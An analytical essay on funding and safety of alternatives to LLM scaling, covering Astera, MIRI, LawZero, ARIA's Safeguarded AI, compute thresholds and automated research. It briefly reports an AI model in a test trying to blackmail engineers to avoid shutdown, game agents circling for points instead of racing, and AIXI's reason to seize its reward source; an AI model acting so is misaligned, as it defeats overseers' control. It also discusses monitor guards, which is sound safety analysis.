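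A funder that values the science can still benefit if AGI never arrives. For example, Astera thinks the work could lead to a visual prosthesis for blind people. In the earlier investment example, the alternative's expected return was $0.5 billion lower than scaling's. If the funder valued the scientific results at $0.5 billion, the alternative's expected return would match scaling's, even if its chance of success stayed at 2%.

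Astera's *Program Update* argues that philanthropy suits work that is risky, slow or unpopular. But the money comes from one donor, who could change his mind, and nearly all of it depends on the assumption that studying the brain is the right approach.

### Could a theory make AI easier to check?

Developers can read every parameter of an LLM but can't yet explain what billions of them do together. Supporters of theory-led design hope to build a system that people can understand from the beginning:

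1. The theory says what the system should compute and what goal, if any, it should pursue.
2. Engineers build each part to do a job that the theory gives it.
3. Mathematicians prove a limit on harmful behaviour, under stated assumptions.
4. Testers check that the finished system and its surroundings meet those assumptions.

Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, shows that the first step is not enough. A single equation defines its goal exactly, but that goal is to maximize its reward, so AIXI could have a reason to seize control of whatever supplies the reward. The theory helps people foresee this danger but doesn't remove it. The third step is difficult for any system that only approximates its theory, because the approximation can fail badly in rare environments, and those may be the ones that matter most for safety.

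The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, spent years on the mathematics behind such a design. One problem it studied was that AIXI stands outside its environment and cannot reason about itself as a machine that people might change or switch off. A real agent also has to act before it works out all the consequences of what it knows. In 2016 MIRI published logical induction, a method for giving sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Like AIXItl, the method can run on a computer but is far too slow to use. In 2020 MIRI said that its main research effort since 2017 had largely failed, and since 2024 it has concentrated on persuading governments and the public to stop the race to superintelligence.

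### LawZero: a predictor without goals

Bengio founded LawZero in 2025 to build Scientist AI, a system that would make predictions without having goals. In his proposal, the system would generate possible explanations of its data, estimate the probability of each, and use them to answer questions. This resembles Solomonoff's theory of prediction, without the added planning that would make it an agent. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical framework for arguing that such a system would be safe. Someone would still have to show that a real trained network behaves as the framework assumes.

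LawZero also wants to use Scientist AI as a guard for other systems. It would estimate the chance that an AI agent's next action will cause harm and block the action if that chance is too high, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The guard would have to be very accurate. Suppose an agent proposes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A guard that caught 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocked 1% of the rest would stop 99 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones.

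LawZero's funding was limited at first. It started with $30 million, enough for about 18 months, and had raised more than $35 million by August 2025, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced support from Canada and Germany. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

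Ministers from both countries cited national independence as well as safety, and part of the money will pay for LawZero's own computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from government pressure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, but two governments are now by far its largest known funders.

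LawZero will not save much computing power if Bengio is right about the scale it needs. He says an AI guard must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, and he wants to train Scientist AI at the same scale as the leading models, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

### Safeguarded AI: checking the work instead of the machine

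Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. Under the original plan, powerful AI would reach users only through a "gatekeeper" that checked its work mathematically. To control a power grid, for example, engineers would write a model of the grid and set a limit on the risk of a blackout. An AI system would then design a controller and write a proof that it keeps the risk within that limit. A small, trusted program would check the proof, so nobody would have to understand how the AI system found it.

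ARIA planned to spend £18 million, or 30% of the budget, on developing specialised machine learning for this purpose, but cancelled the plan in November 2025. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the leading models were improving so quickly that many of the abilities he needed would probably arrive anyway.

His successor, Ammann, updated the plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The new plan moves the £18 million to tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs, and focuses first on cybersecurity. Ammann also considers a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

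The new version of Safeguarded AI is a reason to doubt that safety requires a theory of intelligence. If a proof shows that a program never reveals a password, it doesn't matter whether an LLM wrote the program. But this works only when people can state exactly what they want. They can hardly do that for running a hospital well, so they would still have to trust the system's judgement there.

Conjecture, a start-up in London, tried to make the judgement itself easier to follow. Singh reports that it has investigated an architecture called Cognitive Emulation, which would limit a system's capabilities and make it reason in ways people can understand and control. The approach has not yet produced a general system that outsiders can check. Even if it did, a system restricted to human-like steps might be less capable than an unrestricted rival, and companies would need a reason to choose it.

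### Why theory-led AI could be more dangerous

Two objections to the safety case apply much more to some theory-led designs than to others. One is that a new design might lack the values that LLMs pick up from human text. The other is that its training might be too small for regulators to notice.

| Kind of system | Would it lack values learned from text? | Could it escape rules based on training compute? |
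|---|---|---|
| Approximations of AIXI | Yes, if it learns only from reward | Unlikely, because known methods are very slow |
| Agents that learn only from experience, such as Sutton's | Yes | Possibly, depending on how much experience they need |
| Brain-derived systems, such as Astera's | Yes, unless developers also copy human social instincts or train it on text | Yes, if the method is as efficient as a brain |
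| Predictors without goals, such as Scientist AI | It could learn about values without adopting them | Unlikely at the scale Bengio wants |

Marblestone makes the first objection in Transformer. An LLM learns from a huge sample of human writing and seems to absorb an average of the values in it, which developers can then adjust. An agent trained only on reward doesn't start with those values. Agents that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Marblestone thinks the world may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising LLMs first.

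This is a serious objection to the plans of Sutton and Ineffable Intelligence, which deliberately avoid imitating people. It also matters for brain-derived work, because people have innate drives as well as a learning algorithm, and some of those drives make them care about each other. Byrnes studies how such drives work, partly because copying only the learning algorithm could produce a very capable agent that doesn't care about anyone.

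LLMs' inherited values are not a reliable protection, though. Human writing contains plenty of deceit, and in one of Anthropic's tests a model tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. Developers are also increasingly training LLMs on reward, which could weaken the values absorbed from text. But an LLM still starts with some idea of acceptable behaviour, while the designer of a reward-only agent would have to supply all of it.

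### Training too small for the rules to notice

Some AI laws use training compute to decide which models need the most scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model and reduce the risks. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and applies its strictest requirements only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

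A system trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the lifetime anchor for a brain-like method, would reach a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of California's. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run at the European threshold would cost about $14 million, and one at California's about $139 million. The 2,000 chips in the middle-case programme would need about 145 days to reach the European threshold and almost four years to reach California's. A non-profit or a small company would also fall below California's revenue limit.

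A government that funds AI needing less computing power may weaken its own means of control. European officials can designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold, but they would first have to know that it existed and was capable. A training run on 1,000 rented chips is harder to find than a large data centre because it looks like ordinary business. Chip export controls would have the same weakness, since they work only while powerful AI needs many advanced chips.

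Publication makes this harder to manage. McCaleb wants Astera to share its research because he thinks openness will speed up progress on AGI. But if a brain-derived method worked and was as cheap as Byrnes fears, publishing it would give the instructions to anyone who could rent the chips.

Funders can set conditions on research that falls below compute thresholds. A grant could require safety tests whenever a system gains a new ability, and an outside review before the team publishes a method. But if Byrnes is right that a brain-like system will look unimpressive until shortly before it reaches human level, the tests may give little warning.

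## Would anyone pursue it, and would money move if scaling stalled?

Several teams are already pursuing alternatives to LLMs. It is less clear what would happen to their funding if scaling stalled, meaning that spending more on LLMs no longer made them much more capable. Alternatives would look better by comparison, but investors might also lose interest in AI as a whole.

### Would the large laboratories switch within months?

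Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, expects any stall to be short. His argument has four steps:

1. As long as scaling keeps improving LLMs, the leading laboratories do not need a new approach and will not risk one.
2. If scaling stops working, they will test the proposals they already have.
3. After "a few months of confusion", they will find one that works.
4. They can then enlarge it quickly, because they have already built the data centres, and progress will resume from where it stopped.

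Past changes of method took much longer than a few months. The table shows how long three ideas took to get from their first appearance to the success that made them standard. The reasons in the last column are partly a matter of judgement.

| Method | Idea available | Breakthrough | Delay | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural networks | 1989 (most of the algorithms) | 2012 (ImageNet contest) | 23 years | Slow chips |
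| Transformers | 2017 | 2022 (ChatGPT) | 5 years | Scaling up |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 2017 (AlphaZero) | 2024 (o1) | 7 years | LLMs too weak to learn from their own attempts |

Deep learning is the closest match to Alexander's scenario. When Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1993, logic programming had disappointed many of its backers, and researchers already had most of the algorithms for deep learning. The field still took about two decades to switch to deep learning.

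Alexander answers that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up, which the laboratories have already done, and that a new method could use the machines that LLMs use now. This is convincing for methods that suit those machines. The test run in the earlier section on what a programme needs takes 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. A laboratory with 100,000 chips could finish it in about five minutes, or nine hours if the method ran at 1% of an LLM's efficiency. Engineers would need far longer than that to write a fast version of an unfamiliar algorithm.

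The third step is the weakest, because it assumes that one of the existing proposals is right. World models, Sutton's OaK and the Thousand Brains software have each worked on part of the problem, but none has come close to LLMs in general intellectual work. If the laboratories had ten independent proposals, each with a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 40%. They would need 45 such proposals for a 90% chance.

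Large improvements of this kind also seem to be rare. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues from experience in the field that few purely algorithmic changes have had a massive impact. It names reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the main one, and says even this depended on the right datasets. OpenAI adopted the technique while LLMs were still improving, so Alexander's first step is also too strong. Laboratories adopt new methods while scaling works, at least when they can add them to an LLM.

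Alexander has a second argument for readers who think AGI needs an idea as big as the transformer. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb which says that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. If t years have passed since the last such idea, the chance of waiting more than s further years is:

t / (t + s)

The transformer appeared nine years ago, so there is an even chance of a successor within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an idea as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is an even chance within sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five.

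The same formula gives only a 5% chance of a successor to the transformer in any six months. So Alexander's "few months" depends on the stall making researchers search much harder. If long written reasoning, which he dates to 2024, counts as a big idea, the formula gives an even chance of another within two years. He expects faster progress than these estimates imply, because the number of researchers is growing quickly and AI systems may soon add to it.

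### Has scaling starved other research?

If scaling has crowded out other research, the laboratories will have fewer ideas to try if it stalls. One sceptic in an online discussion said their impression was that about 99% of recent AI investment had gone into turning LLMs into products. That figure is reasonable as a share of capital expenditure, since companies pursuing alternatives to LLMs raise less than 1% of what the four largest companies spend on it. But it is a poor guide to research spending, because OpenAI spent most of its 2024 computing budget on research.

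The best evidence that other approaches get too few resources comes from inside OpenAI. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report in the Irish Times, draws on ten current and former employees. They said the company had moved resources from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT. Researchers have to apply to senior executives for computing credits. According to people close to the company, those who did not work on LLMs were often refused credits, or received too few to find out whether their idea worked. A disappointing result from a small experiment could then seem to justify refusing more credits. The teams behind OpenAI's image and video models also felt neglected.

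Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, was one of the people who left. He wanted to study continual learning, the ability that several critics think LLMs lack. People close to him told the Financial Times that the leadership rejected his requests for staff and computing power. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, reportedly disagreed with his particular approach and thought the existing LLM architecture was more promising, so the refusal may have been a scientific judgement as well as a commercial one.

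OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected the employees' account. He said long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's computing power and investment, and included hundreds of projects that researchers had proposed themselves. Both accounts could be accurate, because a ten-year project to improve LLMs would be foundational research by Chen's description but would not help someone who wanted to replace LLMs.

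Competition seems to have made the company less willing to experiment. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" over ChatGPT after Google released a stronger model. One former employee told the Financial Times that the race to have the best model every quarter pushes companies towards what they already know how to do. This supports Alexander's first step but weakens his second, because projects that never got enough computing power to produce a clear result are not much use as a reserve.

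Researchers who leave can now find money elsewhere. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*, a Wall Street Journal report from January 2026, quotes an investor who calls the venture-backed laboratory "a new thing". Venture capital used to pay mainly for applications of research that universities and large companies had done. Singh reports figures from The Economist showing that fewer than 35% of 29 neolabs had released anything commercial, so at least 19 depended entirely on investors' money. Some alternatives to scaling therefore do have funding, though the new laboratories also draw promising students away from universities, where much of the unfashionable work would otherwise happen.

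### Would anyone outside the leading laboratories try?

In an online debate from around the start of 2024, one participant argued that hardly anyone else would pursue AGI if OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic closed. People who believed in AGI had founded those laboratories when the subject was unfashionable and unprofitable. The participant expected other companies to make one small, profitable improvement after another, and thought they might take decades longer to reach AGI. Former employees could start new companies, but many would lack the skill to lead them or to raise billions.

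Others in the debate replied that inventions rarely depend on a few people. They argued that several people were close to inventing the telephone when Alexander Graham Bell patented it, and that cheap computing power would similarly bring new teams to AI.

The neolabs founded since then count against the claim about money. Sutskever and Murati left OpenAI and raised billions without a product, and LeCun, Silver and Dean also started companies after leaving Meta and Google. But these founders came from a few large companies, so the participant may have been right that a few organisations produced most of the people willing to try.

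Ben Spector of Flapping Airplanes is an exception. According to Mint, he was a 25-year-old doctoral student at Stanford when he pitched the company to investors, with no product idea and no plans to make money soon.

These companies raised their money during a boom. Mint reports that investors were hunting for the next OpenAI, so the success of LLMs helped fund attempts to replace them. The neolabs' fundraising therefore does not show that private investors would fund AGI research if LLMs disappointed them. Funders with other motives, such as Astera or the Chinese government, would be more likely to continue.

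### Could a small team succeed without much money?

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that general intelligence may have a fairly simple core that a small group could discover. His main evidence is the brain. The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The plan for the whole brain also has to fit in the genome, which is small. Evolution had little time to change the brain after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, yet people went on to invent science and space rockets, which our ancestors on the savannah had no use for.

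One objection is that someone would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that technologies with enormous profit potential rarely appear long after they became possible, though it does happen, as with wheels on suitcases. He also points out that researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data before Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework, so even a simple answer can take a long time to find.

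Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he says nobody knows. He thinks it would become far more capable than people within two years of looking relevant to AGI. He also thinks that it could be trained on ordinary graphics hardware and that the last stage would take at most 30 person-years.

That estimate covers only the last stage. Byrnes acknowledges that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex, and have produced dozens of conflicting theories of its layers. His argument shows how a small team could complete the work, but it doesn't show that the whole search would be cheap.

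Readers raised several objections in the comments on the essay. One reader expects a crude version to come first, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning. Training it would cost about $1.4 billion by the earlier estimate. A large laboratory could then build a powerful system well before anyone could do it on a gaming computer.

The same commenter doubts that a system would pass quickly from human ability to far beyond it. Byrnes compares the system he expects to AlphaZero, which also started from nothing. The commenter estimates from AlphaZero's predecessor that going from a skilled Go player to a level far above the best human, a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations of human skill, took 30 to 300 times more computing power. For AI in general, the commenter expects each tenfold increase in computing power to add only about 1.2 standard deviations near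 the top of the human range. If that rate held throughout, the same gain would need almost 40,000 times as much computing power.

Another objection is that the brain may depend on something like 20 separate innovations, because evolution works by small steps and each step usually has to be useful by itself. Each innovation would make an AI system somewhat better and could be hard to find. A different commenter answered that a person who copied a modern steam engine piece by piece might have nothing that worked until the last piece was in place, even though engineers had developed the engine gradually. Byrnes answers that a system with only some of the pieces would do nothing an LLM could not already do, so few people would notice it.

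The history of LLMs supports the critics more than it supports Byrnes. The study by Gundlach and colleagues described earlier, which MIT FutureTech summarises in *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, traced most efficiency gains to methods that small teams are poorly placed to discover. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes calls the usual picture of many steady improvements somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he attributes it to LLMs' dependence on data and computing power, which he does not expect a brain-like system to share, though nobody can test this until someone has the algorithm.

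### What a stall would do to the investment

In the earlier example, an investor put $1 billion into scaling for a return of $1.5 billion, rather than into an alternative with a 2% chance of returning $50 billion. Suppose a stall lowers the return from scaling to $0.8 billion. The alternative's expected return is still $1 billion, which is now $0.2 billion more than scaling's. The chance of success it needs to beat scaling falls from 3% to 1.6%.

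But the alternative still returns, on average, only what the investor put in. Someone who can keep the $1 billion has no financial reason to take the risk, so investors may leave AI if scaling stalls. The table shows how other changes would affect the choice, with all returns in billions of dollars.

| What changes | Return from scaling | Expected return from the alternative | Best use of the money |
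|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 1.0 | Scaling |
| Scaling stalls | 0.8 | 1.0 | The alternative, or keeping the money |
| Scaling stalls, and the alternative's chance of success rises to 3% | 0.8 | 1.5 | The alternative |
| Scaling stalls, and the prize falls to $30 billion | 0.8 | 0.6 | Keeping the money |
| Scaling stalls, and the prize arrives ten years later | 0.8 | 0.4 | Keeping the money |

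The last row discounts future money at 10% a year, as before.

The case in the third row could happen if researchers left LLM companies and brought their skills to other designs. The fourth could happen if customers disappointed by one kind of AI became unwilling to pay much for another. After a stall, investors could also think the alternative less likely to succeed, since the failure of the best-funded approach might suggest that AGI is harder than they thought.

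### If a crash cut both budgets

A stall big enough to change investors' minds could also make share prices crash and lenders withdraw. Alternatives would then have a larger share of a smaller total. Suppose they receive 1% of $730 billion a year, or $7.3 billion. If the total fell by 60%, to $292 billion, their share would have to rise to 2.5% to keep the same budget.

They might not get it, because several neolabs depend on Nvidia, which would have less money to invest if orders for its chips collapsed.

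A crash could also slow the discovery of better methods. MIT FutureTech suggests that some apparent progress in algorithms may come from growth in computing power. If companies stopped building bigger machines, they could lose improvements in algorithms as well as in computing power.

A programme with secure funding would benefit from a crash. The middle-case programme described earlier spends $50 million a year on staff and $35 million on chips. If chip rents halved and pay fell by a fifth, its annual bill would fall by about a third, from $85 million to $57.5 million. It could also hire people who had been too expensive during the boom. Astera's ten-year commitment could provide such secure funding, provided its donor's fortune survived the crash.

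Markets can also crash while larger LLMs are still improving as expected. A conflict that interrupted chip production in Taiwan, or a rise in interest rates, could force AI companies to cut their spending. Alternatives would then lose funding without becoming more attractive to investors. In the investment example, scaling would still return $1.5 billion for each $1 billion, so an investor with half as much money would still put all of it into scaling.

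### Could LLMs find their own successor?

Money for LLMs could indirectly pay for a new approach if LLMs became good enough at research to discover one. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported progress towards automated research in 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had, by its own measurements, built an automated research intern. The system can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

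Anthropic reported in a September post that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they are not independent.

People still choose the research direction at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI says its staff set the research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. Humans also supervise Claude's work at Anthropic.

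An outside test found a similar division of labour. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases cannot establish a general limit, but they suggest that running experiments is easier to automate than judging what they mean.

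Discovery Loop is the largest new bet on automated research. CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* reports that Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, which the company announced on 2 December 2026. The company has 43 people, so it raised about $28 million per person.

Discovery Loop's system is meant to propose a hypothesis, run the experiment, evaluate the result and learn from it. In *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop*, Dean writes that the company will start with machine-learning research and be its own first customer. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones para su nueva startup de IA* (2026) reports Dean's claim that each employee is at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knows, but notes that the company has not published supporting data.

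If the claim were true and applied to theory-led research, ten people could do the work of a hundred. The middle-case programme's annual cost would then fall from $85 million to $40 million, plus the cost of running the agents. But the programme also has to come up with a theory, and faster experiments may not help much with that.

Automated search is best at improving something a program can measure quickly, such as a model's error after a short training run. This favours small changes to existing designs. To avoid discarding designs that do well only at larger scale, the system would have to test each one at several sizes, which would make every experiment cost more.

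False leads are another difficulty. Suppose each of 5,000 experiments has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying an important new method. The chance that at least one does is 39%. If the test also wrongly passes 1% of the ordinary ideas, it will produce about 50 false leads. Someone would have to run larger experiments to tell them from the real discovery, if there was one.

Byrnes expects LLMs to help with the search as programming tools and search engines already do, but not to carry it out by themselves, because he thinks they can't work out new ideas without people guiding them. Alexander expects AI researchers to speed up the search further. The evidence so far fits a middle position, in which LLMs make each experiment cheaper but people decide which ones to run, so a laboratory would still have to choose to look for a new design.

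### How the large laboratories hedge

A large company can hedge against a stall in scaling by funding other designs itself, investing in start-ups or waiting to buy one that succeeds. OpenAI hired Shazeer to study new architectures, and Meta has continued LeCun's work on JEPA without him. Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested in Discovery Loop even though its four founders had just left Google. Infobae also lists Hinton and LeCun among the more than 200 individuals who invested in Discovery Loop, so LeCun has a stake in automated research as well as in his own world models.

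A company can spend less by waiting to buy a successful programme than by funding the research itself. Suppose ten independent programmes each cost $0.85 billion and each have a 2% chance of success. Funding all ten would cost $8.5 billion. The chance that at least one succeeds is 18%, so a company that waited and paid $20 billion for the first success would spend about $3.7 billion on average. Google took a similar approach when it bought Hinton's start-up and DeepMind after they had shown results.

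Waiting to buy works only if others pay for the early research. If every large company waits, there may be nothing to buy. Ten programmes would cost more than twice what the company expects to spend on the purchase, and venture investors, governments or donors would have to cover the difference and accept most of the failures.

The successful team must also be willing to sell, and the buyer must notice its success in time. SSI keeps its method secret, and its founder wants to build superintelligence himself. If Byrnes is right that a new design could go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in two years or less, a company that waited for proof might learn of the discovery too late to buy it.
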